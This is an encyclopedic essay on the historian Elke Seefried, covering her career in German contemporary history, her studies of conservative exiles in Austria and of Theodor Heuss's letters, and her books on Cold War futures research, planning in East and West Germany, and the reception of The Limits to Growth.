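# Elke Seefried: historian of contemporary history and of past futures

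## Who is Elke Seefried, and what path led her to the chair in Aachen?

Elke Seefried (born 1971) is a German historian of the twentieth century who holds a chair in modern history at RWTH Aachen, a technical university in far western Germany. Historians of forecasting read her mainly for her book on futures research (*Zukunftsforschung*), the field that formed in the 1950s and 1960s to forecast, plan and imagine the future. Before that book, she worked on German Catholics and conservatives who fled from Hitler to Austria, and on Theodor Heuss, a liberal politician who stayed in Germany and went on writing.

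### Her field, and how careers in it work

Seefried works in contemporary history, known in German as *Zeitgeschichte*, which covers the recent past, roughly from 1917 to the present. West German historians built up the field after the Second World War, at first largely around National Socialism. Hans Rothfels and Theodor Eschenburg founded its best-known journal, the quarterly *Vierteljahrshefte für Zeitgeschichte*, in 1953 (Institut für Zeitgeschichte, *Das Forum der Zeitgeschichtsforschung wird 70*, 2023). Rothfels wrote the opening article, on what the new field should be. He also published an eyewitness report on mass gassings in the first volume (*70 Jahre Vierteljahrshefte für Zeitgeschichte*, 2023).

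The range has since widened, especially from the 1970s on, to include the two German states after 1945 and Europe in its global setting (Institut für Zeitgeschichte's *Vierteljahrshefte für Zeitgeschichte* page). Historians still argue about where the field's borders lie. In 2024 the *Vierteljahrshefte* ran a debate on the question, for which Julia Angster wrote about contemporary history between national and global history (Institut für Zeitgeschichte's *Issue 2/2024*). Seefried's own work has likewise moved from the 1930s to the decades after 1945.

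The Institut für Zeitgeschichte München–Berlin (IfZ), founded in 1949, is a research institute for contemporary history that is not part of a university. The journal has its editorial office there. The institute's organisation chart of August 2024 lists research departments in Munich and Berlin, a centre for Holocaust studies, an archive and a library (Institut für Zeitgeschichte, 2024). Another department edits the foreign policy papers of the Federal Republic, and one looks after the documentation centre at Obersalzberg, Hitler's mountain retreat.

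German academics have traditionally needed a habilitation, a second major thesis and examination after the doctorate, to become professors. It takes years, often spent in temporary posts. Seefried completed her doctorate in 2004 and her habilitation in 2013, and became a professor in 2014. Martina Steber, who later succeeded her at the IfZ, waited longer between habilitation and professorship. She completed her doctorate in 2007 and her habilitation in 2015, stood in for absent professors in Augsburg, Konstanz and Wuppertal, and became a professor in 2022.

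### The exiles in Austria

Seefried trained in business administration as well as history. *Autorinnen und Autoren*, a list of contributors from the publisher De Gruyter, gives her the title Dipl.-Betriebswirtin (FH), a business degree from a university of applied sciences. The list gives no year for the degree, but it would usually have come before her university studies. She studied modern history and political science at Erlangen-Nürnberg and Augsburg and took her doctorate at Augsburg in 2004. That date comes from *Prof. Elke Seefried*, a profile on the website of the Research Institute for Sustainability (RIFS) in Potsdam, where she was later a fellow.

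The dissertation was about German political exile in Austria between 1933 and 1938. Austria was an odd refuge, because in 1933 its chancellor, Engelbert Dollfuss, shut down parliament and began building a *Ständestaat*, an authoritarian state meant to represent people through their occupational estates (*Stände*) instead of parties. Refugees from Germany faced no language barrier there, and writers such as Walter Mehring and Carl Zuckmayer came. But the Deutsche Nationalbibliothek, in an online account of the exile countries, describes political mistrust of the newcomers, and an antisemitism and extreme conservatism that drove some of them on to other countries. When Germany annexed Austria in March 1938, those who had stayed had to flee again.

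Seefried first wrote about exiles on the left, in a 22-page journal article on social democrats and socialists, *Sozialdemokraten und Sozialisten im österreichischen Exil 1933/34* (2002). The book that grew out of the dissertation, *Reich und Stände* ("Empire and Estates"; Droste, 2006, 594 pages), centres instead on Catholics and adherents of the "conservative revolution", a label for right-wing intellectuals of the 1920s who rejected the Weimar Republic and its liberalism.

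Its title names the two ideas at the centre of its argument. The exiles opposed Hitler and wanted to join forces against the Third Reich, but they were united mostly by ideas other than parliamentary democracy. One was the *Reich*, which they modelled on a medieval European empire and made more national, even nationalist, once they were in exile. The other was an order of estates to supplement or replace parliament. Seefried traces this second idea from Weimar into Dollfuss's Austria, and she argues that the two ideas held the Catholic exiles and the conservative revolutionaries together. Both ideas also mixed easily with Austrian conservatism, which helped the exiles gain influence in the country's press. She then follows the exiles past 1945, through their return and into post-war Germany, asking which of their convictions survived flight and exile and which changed.

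This summary follows a 2012 review in *Buchbesprechungen* by the political scientist Richard Saage. He considered the book a pioneering study because researchers had paid little or no attention to Austria as a country of exile and had mostly studied artists, scholars and the left. They knew that there had been Catholic and conservative émigrés, but hardly anyone had worked on them. Saage also called the book a standard work for the quantity of its material, and praised its method. Seefried writes a history of ideas without treating the ideas as a closed doctrine or reducing them to social conditions. She asks what the ideas led people to do, and considers them in relation to the asylum rules and the economic and political system under which the exiles had to live.

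Saage's review raises no objections, so it is not very informative. Its point about new ground needs a small qualification, because a Regensburg dissertation of 1975, *Die österreichische Wochenschrift "Der christliche Ständestaat"*, had already dealt with German emigration in Austria through one Viennese weekly. Seefried widened the subject to a whole political milieu, including its roots before 1933 and its afterlife following the war. Saage locates the exiles' influence in journalism and in their own later conduct, and does not credit them with having steered the Austrian government's policy.

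The exiles' empire and estates were designs for a political order that did not exist, and in the book Seefried took them seriously as reasons for action. She later returned to this theme.

### The letters of Theodor Heuss

Her next large work was an edition of letters by Theodor Heuss (1884–1963), a liberal journalist and politician who in 1949 became the first president of the Federal Republic. A Stuttgart foundation dedicated to his memory is publishing his papers in four series, which include eight volumes of letters from 1892 to 1963 (Friedrich-Naumann-Stiftung, 2019). Michael Dorrmann edited the letters from the Weimar years, Heuss's *Bürger der Weimarer Republik*. Seefried edited Heuss's *In der Defensive* (2009) ("On the Defensive"), which covers the Nazi period from 1933 to 1945.

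According to its catalogue entry, the Heuss volume contains 194 letters, most of them previously unknown, and runs to 646 pages. Seefried's introduction, *Einführung* (2009), takes up 56 of those pages. The letters cover the years from Hitler's appointment as chancellor in January 1933 until Germany's defeat in 1945. Heuss soon lost nearly all his public offices and posts. In the summary that accompanies the volume, he appears as a man of the educated middle class who looked for room to live and work in a hostile state and kept defending liberal convictions as a writer.

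These twelve years matter more for his reputation than any others. *Mit Nazis reden?*, a review of Heuss's 1932 study of Hitler's movement, notes that Heuss rarely causes controversy. People argue mostly about his dealings with National Socialism, above all his vote on 23 March 1933 for the Enabling Act, which allowed Hitler's government to make laws without parliament. All five liberals in the Reichstag voted for it. Most of them had wanted to, and Heuss went along. A separate edition of documents covers that vote, so a reader who wants the whole case needs both books. The jacket of Seefried's volume suggests how mixed the correspondence is by showing a letter Heuss wrote in June 1938 to Wilhelm Stapel, a nationalist and antisemitic publicist.

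The volume is a selection, averaging some sixteen letters a year, so its picture of Heuss depends on what the editor chose. The foundation behind it exists partly to honour him. It set up a four-member academic advisory board for the edition, and its sponsors for this volume ranged from the Robert Bosch Stiftung, Daimler and Porsche to the sociologist Ralf Dahrendorf. The letters are no less useful for this, but the phrase about defending liberal convictions is the edition's own reading of Heuss rather than an outside assessment.

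Reviewers have praised the series more than Seefried's part in it. The Friedrich-Naumann-Stiftung (2020) again called the edition exemplary when reviewing a later volume, from Heuss's time as president. But another editor prepared that volume, and the foundation belongs to the same liberal tradition as Heuss. The reviewer's one regret was that Heuss's vote for the Enabling Act came up only in passing in those later letters.

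### Munich, Augsburg and Potsdam

Seefried completed her habilitation at the University of Munich in 2013 with the study of futures research that made her name. In 2014 she became both professor at Augsburg and second deputy director of the IfZ. The university and the institute fill the two posts in a joint procedure, so the same person teaches in Augsburg and helps run the institute in Munich, which has a three-member directorate. The institute's 2024 organisation chart lists Andreas Wirsching, who had sat on the advisory board of the Heuss edition, as director.

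RIFS gives Seefried's Augsburg post in English as "Full Professor for Modern History". The German title was *Professorin für Neueste Geschichte*, literally professor of "most recent history", which is closer to what she does.

At the IfZ she also worked on the *Vierteljahrshefte*. The January 2017 masthead lists her as one of five members of the editorial staff, under the chief editor Jürgen Zarusky and a deputy (Institut für Zeitgeschichte (2017)). The staff first read each submission without the author's name, then send it to outside referees in Germany and abroad. They decide on publication together with the journal's editors at meetings three times a year. According to the anniversary essay, the staff had already been gaining influence over the journal decades earlier, when Martin Broszat was pressing for reforms. By April 2024 Seefried was no longer on the masthead and Steber was (Institut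 für Zeitgeschichte's *Vierteljahrshefte für Zeitgeschichte* (2024)). The two issues don't show when Seefried joined or left the staff.

During her Augsburg years, she led a research project on the history of sustainability since the 1970s. She was also a senior fellow at the Potsdam institute now called RIFS, which lists her among its alumni. Its profile of her gives no dates for the fellowship and is out of date, since it still places her in Augsburg and at the IfZ.

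### Aachen

Seefried moved to RWTH Aachen in 2020. *Neues aus der Institutsleitung*, a press release from the Institut für Zeitgeschichte (IfZ) dated 31 May 2022, gives that year and introduces Steber as her successor as second deputy director from 1 June 2022. The release doesn't say when Seefried's term ended. Because the Munich post came with the Augsburg professorship, she probably gave up both around the time of the move. If so, the IfZ took until June 2022 to install a successor.

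The chair's full name is *Lehrstuhl für Neuzeit (19.-21. Jh.) mit ihren Wissens- und Technikkulturen*, the chair for the modern era (nineteenth to twenty-first centuries) with its cultures of knowledge and technology. RWTH Aachen's publications database also gives an alternative name, *Lehrstuhl für Neuere Geschichte* ("chair of modern history"). The longer title suits both a technical university and a historian of experts and their forecasts. Publications under the chair's name cover subjects as varied as the expulsion of scholars from Aachen's technical university under the Nazis, plant disease as a problem for German colonial farming in Africa, and the founding of the West German environment ministry after the Chernobyl accident.

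Seefried also appears to run the Historical Institute. RWTH Aachen's directory entry *Historisches Institut Geschäftsführung* lists her e-mail address as the management contact, with the heading *Geschäftsführender Direktor* (managing director) below it, but gives no name or term of office. German institutes commonly rotate this job among their professors, so it may well be temporary.

She also advises the Bundeskanzler-Willy-Brandt-Stiftung, the foundation that preserves the memory of Willy Brandt, the Social Democrat who was chancellor from 1969 to 1974. In July 2026 the foundation's *Committees* page listed her, as a professor at RWTH Aachen, among the fifteen members of its International Advisory Board.

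## What does her book on futures research argue?

In 2007 Andreas Wirsching, who had supervised Seefried's dissertation, suggested that she write her habilitation thesis on the history of forecasting. The thesis became *Zukünfte. Aufstieg und Krise der Zukunftsforschung 1945–1980* (2015) ("Futures: The Rise and Crisis of Futures Research"), which is free to read online. It won the Carl Erdmann Prize of the Association of German Historians. For the English edition, *Shaping Tomorrow's World* (2024), translated by Patricia C. Sutcliffe and Alison Kraft, Seefried revised the text and extended its coverage into the 1980s.

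She asks how people in the Western industrial countries came to believe that science could explore and steer the future, what governments did with the results, and why the belief faded so soon. She argues that it grew out of the Cold War and the technological optimism of the 1960s, and that it faded around 1970, before the first oil crisis of 1973. In her view, futures researchers themselves did most to undermine it.

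The book covers the United States and Western Europe, looks most closely at West Germany, and follows some networks into the socialist countries. Seefried read Robert Jungk's papers in Salzburg, those of the French political thinker Bertrand de Jouvenel in Paris, and the files of the Ford Foundation, the OECD and UNESCO. The records of one Berlin institute were still in a successor's cellar. She also used ministry files in Koblenz, which document some of the consultations with the government in great detail. She had less archival material on the American side because the sociologist Daniel Bell's papers were still closed, she could trace none left by the mathematician Olaf Helmer, and the American think tanks allow historians only limited access to their archives.

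### Methods from the Cold War

The methods go back to the Second World War, when British and American scientists applied statistics to military operations. They compared sinking rates, for instance, and found that depth charges hit more often if they went off at varying depths. After 1945 the American government kept paying for such work. Its spending on research and development rose from 1.3 billion dollars in 1951 to 15 billion in 1967.

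Some of this money went to think tanks, formally independent institutes that worked largely on government contracts. The best known was the RAND Corporation in California, which the US Air Force had founded. Its researchers drew on game theory, the study of decisions in a conflict, and above all on cybernetics, a new science of communication and control in machines, living things and societies. They reasoned that if a society worked through feedback like a machine, a computer could simulate it and show what a decision would lead to.

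RAND also developed Delphi, a method of questioning experts in several rounds without revealing who gave which answer. Suppose most of a panel expect a new technology by 1980 and one member says 2010. The organisers report the results to everyone and ask the dissenter to explain, who might answer that the machines will stay too expensive. In the next round, all the panel members can change their dates.

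In RAND's large Delphi study of 1964, the experts on average expected central "information banks" to be accessible by 1980, flights to Mars by 2000, and a symbiosis of human and machine by 2020. Seefried (2017), in a lecture also called *Zukünfte*, says the information banks anticipated the internet and treats the whole list as a sign of the experts' enthusiasm for technology. She does not assess how accurate the predictions were, partly because a published forecast can change what people do. But the Mars date shows that a Delphi panel can agree and still be wrong. Helmer, who worked on the method at RAND, defended it by arguing that experts' intuition and background knowledge were more reliable than any comparable alternative.

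A scenario is more open than a forecast, since it describes one possible path from the present into the future. Comparing several scenarios shows which choices are available. Between 1979 and 1982, for example, a commission of the West German parliament drew up four paths for energy policy, two with nuclear power and two without. The physicist Herman Kahn had earlier used scenarios at RAND to think through the likely consequences of a nuclear war. In *Steering the future*, Seefried (2013) finds some of these scenarios cynical. She also quotes Kahn's view that a realistic war game might predict parts of the future "quite accurately", so Kahn was still using scenarios to make predictions.

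According to Seefried, the think tanks supplied the tools, while the idea of a general science of the future came from transatlantic exchanges. The Congress for Cultural Freedom, an anti-communist network of intellectuals that the CIA supported, was an important meeting place. From 1961 the Ford Foundation, hoping to strengthen Western democracy, paid for de Jouvenel's project in Paris and Geneva, Futuribles, whose name combines the French words for "future" and "possible". De Jouvenel thought that nobody could truly know the future, but that people could identify desirable futures and work towards them.

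The Cold War also led its opponents to take up futures research. In 1964 members of the Western peace movement started Mankind 2000, an initiative that sought out scientists in the socialist states to discuss how to secure peace. Seefried therefore rejects the idea that Western Europe simply imported the field from America.

### Three thinking styles

Seefried sorts the founders by thinking style (*Denkstil*), a term she takes from the immunologist Ludwik Fleck. In the 1930s Fleck argued that scientists perceive and interpret things in ways they share with a group, so no science is neutral. Following him, she examines each researcher's training, politics and experience as well as their methods.

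De Jouvenel and the physicist and philosopher Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker represent the normative style. They asked which futures would be good and wanted to bring order to a world that technical change seemed to have disrupted. Both saw looking ahead as an art that depended on the practitioner's judgement, and both avoided the word "futurology". Weizsäcker preferred *Mellontik*, from a Greek word for what is about to happen. Seefried calls their idea of the art elitist.

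The empirical-positivist style dominated the 1960s. Its adherents believed that modern techniques could yield objective knowledge about the future, and used trend extrapolation, Delphi surveys and computer simulations. Seefried places Kahn and Helmer in this group, along with Karl Steinbuch, a professor of telecommunications in Karlsruhe who made cybernetics popular in West Germany. Steinbuch expected pupils to phone central data banks for their lessons, so that teaching machines could replace many teachers. Seefried criticises this as a mechanical view of human beings. She suspects that American models impressed West Germans so much because Nazi large-scale research had left them no planning tradition they could decently use.

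The historian and bestselling author Robert Jungk and the political scientist Ossip K. Flechtheim worked in the critical-emancipatory style. Many in this group had suffered persecution or exile under the Nazis, and the New Left influenced their thinking. They believed that knowledge of the future gives power to those who have it, and they wanted ordinary people to help design the future. Jungk complained that the positivists merely extended existing trends.

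The three styles overlapped more in the 1960s than one would expect from their labels. Jungk, who championed planning from below, also hailed the planner as the prototype of a new humanity. Seefried notes this herself, and it supports her larger point that most futures researchers of the decade, whatever their politics, thought the future could be steered. The researchers still fought bitterly over prestige and money.

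### Advising the government in Bonn

Politicians were receptive. Early in 1969 the Social Democrats declared in a programme that science now made it possible to look ahead and promote desirable developments. The Zentrum Berlin für Zukunftsforschung (ZBZ), a futures research centre founded in 1968, offered to help. Its first chairman, Heinz Hermann Koelle, was an aerospace engineer who had worked at NASA. The centre's staff considered their method suitable for any subject, so they were ready to model research, education, energy, transport or cities.

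In 1969 and 1970 the ZBZ wrote several reports for the planning department of the Federal Chancellery, with little success. Seefried explains that the researchers had raised high hopes by claiming expertise in every field of policy, and then had to compete with specialists in each. They also overestimated how far a society behaves like a system. Political decisions depend partly on unspoken considerations, which are hard to model. In the book she adds that researchers and ministry officials thought and spoke differently.

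Weizsäcker's work on energy in the mid-1970s shows in more detail how such advice could go wrong. He then headed a Max Planck institute in Starnberg that studied the conditions of life in a scientific and technical world. In 1974 the research minister, Horst Ehmke, set up an advisory committee and asked Weizsäcker to chair it. Fifteen senior figures from science, industry and the trade unions joined. The government evidently hoped that such a respected scientist would calm the dispute over nuclear power.

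In June 1975 Weizsäcker gave the committee a paper on energy policy. He recommended giving energy-saving technology first priority and held that the state had no duty to keep energy cheap. He saw no compelling reason to advise against the nuclear reactor programme, which ran until 1985, but wanted further studies before any final commitment. In a "personal closing remark", he suggested that if energy production grew very little, the country might move to another source, perhaps solar power, without ever depending mainly on nuclear energy.

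The ministry had at first taken the paper as broad support for its policy. The parliamentary state secretary, Volker Hauff, complained that the closing remark weakened the recommendations. Ernst Wolf Mommsen of Krupp pointed out that the chancellor had already backed nuclear power stations, and said the recommendations ruined the paper. Weizsäcker would neither endorse nuclear power nor call for a moratorium on it. Seefried concludes that the committee mainly wanted Weizsäcker to legitimise a decision already taken. To gain time, its members passed the matter to a subcommittee and commissioned a study of what a moratorium would cost.

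Weizsäcker meanwhile gave almost the same talk at a Social Democratic conference in Reutlingen and published it in three parts in the weekly *Die Zeit*. With the recommendations now public, the committee adopted them that autumn and sent them to the ministry, but removed the sentence about cheap energy. The government did not pursue a moratorium. A law on saving energy followed in July 1976, and in March 1977 the ministry told the committee that the cabinet's new energy guidelines assumed much slower growth in consumption. The committee credited this to Weizsäcker's advice. Seefried accepts that the paper helped make energy saving a priority, but the committee was judging its own influence, and the oil crisis had already given the government a strong reason to save.

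Later Weizsäcker proposed that supporters and critics of nuclear power write a joint report on its safety. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt refused to commission one because it might suggest that the government had doubts. The politicians were disappointed because they had wanted a clear answer, and Weizsäcker because he had wanted them to keep the question open.

Seefried concludes from cases like these that direct advice to the government achieved little, whereas the same researchers' ideas had a strong political effect when they came through public debate. The energy paper supports her conclusion, since its publication helped to move a committee that had been stalling. It also complicates the contrast a little, because Weizsäcker addressed the ministry and the newspapers at the same time.

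### Ecology, crisis and a more modest field

By then the environment had become the researchers' main subject. Environmental awareness had been growing in the United States since the later 1960s, and photographs from the Apollo missions made the Earth look vulnerable. Ecologists thought in cycles and feedback, much as cyberneticists did, so futures researchers could easily take up their ideas, and they began to do so in 1970 and 1971. *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 computer study that warned of global collapse, then very quickly made the environment a central concern. Steinbuch admired the model, Jungk took up the warning, and Kahn objected that the data were poor and that the study left out technical progress.

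Seefried traces the crisis of futures research largely to this shift. When researchers gave their early warnings, they still assumed that people could avert disaster and so steer the future. But as they went on describing a technical civilisation out of control, they grew less sure that they could predict and plan. They began to stress how uncertain their statements were, which weakened the promise on which they had built the field. The failures in Bonn added to the doubts. Then the economic troubles of the 1970s made growth attractive again, and in the nuclear dispute each side brought its own experts, so expertise no longer looked objective.

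As futures research declined in West Germany, Weizsäcker's institute in Starnberg closed in 1981, and by 1982 the country's main society for futures research and two other institutions had closed too. Specialised institutes for energy and the environment took over much of the work. Rolf Kreibich, a leading figure in the field, founded a new institute in Berlin, which struggled to win contracts at first but survived.

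In the English edition, Seefried emphasizes what the researchers learned more strongly and describes a "pragmatic turn". Many accepted that they could not know the future objectively. They continued to build models but combined them with written scenarios, which could include values and social change. The parliamentary commission's four energy paths, for instance, used both figures and qualitative description.

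They also began to talk with the people whom plans would affect. Jungk's "future workshops" brought these people into the planning to imagine alternatives and discuss which would suit them best. The ZBZ, by contrast, had originally offered to model any subject for any ministry. Seefried also describes how part of the Western field became more commercial in the late 1970s, turning to technology as a source of economic growth.

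### How the book has fared

Reviewers welcomed the German edition. Lucian Hölscher, a pioneer of the history of the future, called it a milestone in the *Historische Zeitschrift*. In *Technikgeschichte*, Isabell Schrickel credited Seefried with opening up the subject for contemporary history and particularly praised her reconstruction of people's motives, arguments and networks. Torsten Kathke, on the website H-Soz-Kult, considered the book fundamental. A reviewer in *pro zukunft*, signing as S. W., predicted that it would become the standard work. All this praise comes from De Gruyter's page for the book, and a publisher is unlikely to quote criticism there. Two of the reviewers also have ties to Seefried or her subject. Seefried had tried out her ideas in Hölscher's research seminar, and *pro zukunft* is the magazine of the library in Salzburg that Jungk founded.

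Berghahn, which publishes the translation, quotes the *Historische Zeitschrift* and *pro zukunft* again. Both quotations are translated from the journals' comments on the German original, so they don't cover Seefried's revisions.

Kathke, who praises the book, describes it as a study mainly of Western, or West German and American, futures research. In the German edition, the part on West Germany takes up 178 of 508 pages of text, and several West Germans also have leading roles in the part on the field's origins. That is a lot for a book whose subtitle mentions no country, and the findings about government advice rest on this one case. The English edition names West Germany in its subtitle but gives it less room. Sections explicitly about the country make up roughly a sixth of the text, and there is a new section on forecasting in the socialist states. The German edition's long chapter on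 advice to the federal government has no equivalent chapter in the English one, so readers interested in that still need the original. Seefried says she has not written a global history and has used no primary sources from the Global South.

"Crisis", which no longer appears in the English subtitle, is a fair word for what happened to the West German institutes and to the claim to predict and control the future. It fits the international field less well. The World Future Studies Federation, a network that crossed the Cold War divide and extended into developing countries, was founded only in 1973, and Seefried shows its members trying new methods through the rest of the decade.

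The closest rival account is *The Future of the World* (2018) by the Swedish historian Jenny Andersson, who had led a research group on the subject at Sciences Po in Paris. According to Seefried, Andersson sees one fundamental conflict, between those who wanted to control the future to preserve the existing order and those who saw it as a product of human imagination. Seefried finds some of her own theses echoed in the book. But she disputes the view, which she attributes to Andersson among others, that futures studies belonged only to the social sciences. Her own book supports her on this point, since a mathematician (Helmer), two physicists (Kahn and Weizsäcker) and two engineers (Steinbuch and Koelle) play prominent roles in it.

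Andersson's single dividing line has the advantage of making power central, and it fits Kahn and Jungk well. Weizsäcker is harder to place on either side of it. He chaired a government committee and disliked Jungk's attacks on the nuclear industry, but he also advocated an "ascetic world culture" that would deliberately forgo some technical progress. Seefried's category of a normative style can include him.

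## What has she found about planning, progress and sustainability?

Seefried's book on futures research looks at the field mainly from the West, but she has also compared planning in the two German states. Historians here use "planning" to mean organised action by states and experts to shape society in advance. *Plan und Planung* ("Plan and Planning") (Seefried and Hoffmann, 2018) collects papers from a workshop that the IfZ organised in late 2015, on fields as different as education, trade unions, foreign policy and the rebuilding of Berlin. Her co-editor, Dierk Hoffmann, is a historian of the East German planned economy.

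### Planning in the two German states

East Germany's ruling communist party, the SED, claimed to know the laws of history and ran the economy by five- and seven-year plans, an example that had discredited planning in West Germany. Yet around 1960 politicians in both states came to believe that science would let them plan the future. Their economies were growing, post-war reconstruction seemed complete, and their administrations needed new ways of handling information. Both governments turned to cybernetics, computers and expert forecasts, and both looked further ahead. West German planning staffs planned up to 15 years ahead, and the East German foreign ministry planned 15 to 20 years ahead.

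Seefried and Hoffmann accept "planning euphoria", a phrase historians often use for the 1960s, only with strong reservations, because fear drove planning as well as confidence. East Germans had left in huge numbers until the SED built the Berlin Wall in 1961. West Germany had a small recession in 1966, and its politicians worried about a "technological gap" after an OECD study estimated that the United States spent about fifteen times as much on research as West Germany. Planners in both states looked mostly to the West. West Germany took the United States, and later Japan, as its model, while the SED compared East Germany with West Germany and the United States.

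Seefried's chapter in the volume, written with the historian Andreas Malycha, shows how far East German forecasters relied on American methods while denouncing Western futurology. By early 1968 they had produced 17 forecasts and 52 partial ones. The biology forecast predicted artificial organs, much longer lives and complete genetic control of heredity. Its lists resemble those in RAND's 1964 Delphi study. The science ministry expected pharmaceutical output to rise from 1 billion marks in 1965 to 3.4 billion in 1980. The forecasters gave too little attention to what East Germany could afford.

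The SED's leaders had wanted these forecasts, but forecasting conflicted with their doctrine. Describing several possible futures implied that the future was undecided, whereas the party taught that history was heading for a classless society under its leadership. Experts could also use the cybernetic idea of self-regulation to argue for decentralising decisions. Walter Ulbricht, the party leader who promoted forecasting, therefore supervised it through a working group he chaired, and the government kept the results secret. His successor, Erich Honecker, restricted both cybernetics and the forecasting groups. In 1971 Kurt Hager, the SED's leading ideologist, warned that describing socialist society as a cybernetic system would hollow out its class character.

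West German politicians lost confidence in planning at about the same time, partly for the reasons Seefried gives for the crisis of futures research and partly because citizens wanted a say in the plans. Seefried and Hoffmann argue that planning continued, although many historians have treated this period as its end. West Berlin's administration developed a "careful urban renewal" that involved residents. The foreign ministry's planning staff in Bonn, which had never promised much, gained influence in the late 1970s and 1980s. Planning also expanded in energy and environmental policy, and in West German policing, where computers created new possibilities for fighting terrorism. Both German states took part in the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, where researchers from East and West worked together on energy and other subjects. The editors add that technocratic ambitions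 returned in the 1990s, when politicians preferred to talk of "strategy".

The evidence for this is stronger for West Germany than for East Germany. Planners in East Berlin did respond to criticism of wholesale demolition, but Harald Engler, who wrote the chapter on Berlin, thinks residents' participation there was often just for show. East German diplomats had more room to plan in the early 1970s, after other countries recognised their state, but lost it as foreign currency ran short. The volume also leaves out economic planning, which other historians had already studied and where the East German decline was most obvious. Seefried and Hoffmann themselves say that the SED brought planning back under tighter political control in the 1970s.

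### *The Limits to Growth* and its readers

Doubts about planning coincided with doubts about economic growth. In *Towards The Limits to Growth?*, Seefried (2011) traces both through the reception of *The Limits to Growth* in West Germany and Britain in 1972 and 1973. The book was a report to the Club of Rome, a circle of scientists, intellectuals and industrialists founded in 1968. The Club rejected a first design for the study as too complex and slow, then turned to Jay Forrester, an MIT engineer who had built computer models of industry and cities. Seefried considers this decision far-reaching because it more or less restricted the project to what could be expressed in numbers in a model. Forrester's student Dennis Meadows led the team that wrote the report.

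The model contained five quantities: population, agricultural production, natural resources, industrial production and pollution. The team used growth figures from 1900 to 1970 and connected the quantities through feedback loops. For example, more industry produces more goods but also uses up resources and adds pollution, which can affect industry and population after a delay. In the "standard run", the team assumed that social, political, technical and economic development would not change. Population and industry then grew exponentially, by a steady percentage, so each year's increase was larger than the last. They passed the level that the earth could support and fell suddenly, within a hundred years. The team called this pattern "overshoot and collapse". When the team assumed more recycling or substitutes for scarce materials, the runs ended in the same way.

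They concluded that people should deliberately stop the growth of population and capital and aim for a "state of global equilibrium". People would lose some freedoms, such as having any number of children. Activities that need few resources, like education, music and art, could keep growing.

According to Seefried, the book appealed partly because it suited two groups with little else in common. People who disliked growth found scientific support in it, while people who believed in planning admired the computer model and the call for worldwide control. Alan Cottrell, chief scientific adviser to the British prime minister Edward Heath, called Forrester's approach the most important development of its kind since Keynes's *General Theory*. The authors encouraged such trust by saying that a computer could trace the consequences of their assumptions "without error", though they also said that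 their graphs were not exact predictions. Meadows counted two and a half million copies sold by autumn 1973, and estimates of total sales run to 10 or 12 million.

Some of the keenest readers were conservatives. Herbert Gruhl, a Christian Democratic member of the West German parliament, wanted a strong state, if necessary a dictatorship, to limit births and consumption. In Britain, Edward Goldsmith used his journal *The Ecologist* to advocate small self-sufficient communities and authoritarian population control. More moderate readers distinguished between quantitative and "qualitative" growth. They argued that the economy could keep growing if it did less damage to nature and improved people's lives in ways that output figures don't measure. Richard von Weizsäcker told the Christian Democrats in 1972 that growth was "not an absolute value, but a dependent variable".

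The critics also had strong arguments. The economist Wilfred Beckerman objected that the model ignored prices, which rise when a raw material becomes scarce and give firms a reason to look for substitutes. A research group at the University of Sussex pointed out that every model depends on its makers' assumptions. One member, Christopher Freeman, called the study "Malthus with a computer", comparing it to Thomas Malthus's failed forecast about population, which had also underrated technical progress. Argentinian scientists known as the Bariloche Group argued that zero growth would preserve Western dominance and deny poorer countries their chance to grow, and they built their own world model.

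Seefried finds that West Germans debated the book with more excitement and more fear for survival, while the British paid more attention to its methods. She explains the difference largely by politics. Britain was in the middle of bitter industrial disputes, and the Labour Party's main worry was unemployment. Heath's government set up a committee on world trends, but it concentrated on population growth in developing countries and on Britain's dependence on imported food and raw materials. Criticism of economic growth played no part in its work. In West Germany such criticism came from both left and right, and Seefried counts it among the causes of the Greens' founding.

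The study's own effect is harder to judge. In 2011 Seefried noted that the political effects of scientific knowledge are difficult to measure. Chancellor Willy Brandt's government had already created a department for environmental protection in 1969–70, two years before the study was published. Seefried (2023) goes further in *Geschichte der Zukunft* ("History of the Future"), claiming that the study fundamentally advanced environmental policy and the environmental movement in Germany and Europe. Her evidence from 1972 and 1973 best supports the narrower claim that it lent scientific authority and publicity to doubts that were already spreading.

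### Did the idea of progress survive?

Historians of the 1970s and 1980s also disagree about these doubts. *Vorgeschichte der Gegenwart* ("Prehistory of the Present"), edited by Raphael, Doering-Manteuffel and Schlemmer, has two chapters on the subject side by side. Fernando Esposito's runs "from no future to posthistoire". Posthistoire is the feeling that history no longer leads anywhere. Seefried asks in the title of her chapter whether there was a break in the understanding of progress.

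In Esposito's view, the future, which earlier generations had expected to be open, closed in these decades. In an essay on the subject, Esposito quotes the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote in the mid-1980s that utopian energies seemed exhausted and the horizon of the future had contracted. Seefried's research adds evidence for this view. Futures researchers turned from promising prosperity to predicting disaster, and planners planned less far ahead. In the 1980s both German governments looked to history for a sense of identity. Seefried and Hoffmann leave open how far this interest in the past replaced the earlier interest in the future.

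Seefried argues that people revised the idea of progress but kept it. In *Rethinking Progress*, Seefried (2015) looks for the origins of the modern talk of sustainability in this revision between 1970 and 2000. Her earlier article on *The Limits to Growth* described part of it, the shift from "standard of living" to "quality of life", which included a healthy environment and a share in decisions as well as income. In the 1980s, West German and Dutch scholars developed the concept of "ecological modernisation". They expected new technology to use resources so much more efficiently that the economy could grow without consuming more of them. They still expected technology to improve life, but they took into account the damage done by earlier growth.

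The Social Democrats (SPD) are a good test because they had tied themselves closely to progress. In their 1959 Godesberg Programme they had kept their distance from far-reaching planning, with the communist economies in mind. By the end of the 1960s they were calling for medium- and long-term planning and for the state to promote technical progress. As chancellor, Brandt promised to "dare more democracy", which fitted poorly with planning by experts. In 1973 a research group surveyed citizens for a parliamentary committee and found that they wanted more research on health, education and the environment and less on nuclear power and defence. The Social Democrats who ran the research ministry replied that the respondents were not well enough informed.

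By then Erhard Eppler, the SPD minister for development aid, had enthusiastically taken up *The Limits to Growth* and made "quality of life" his central idea. He refused to define it, but associated it with freedom, solidarity, self-determination and access to nature and culture. Brandt was more cautious. He thought the slogan of zero growth was a mockery of the poor, but agreed that growth measured only in quantities was harmful. In 1972 the party put "a better quality of life" into the title of its election manifesto. Seefried suggests that the phrase let the SPD keep an element of planning while dropping its cold, technocratic image.

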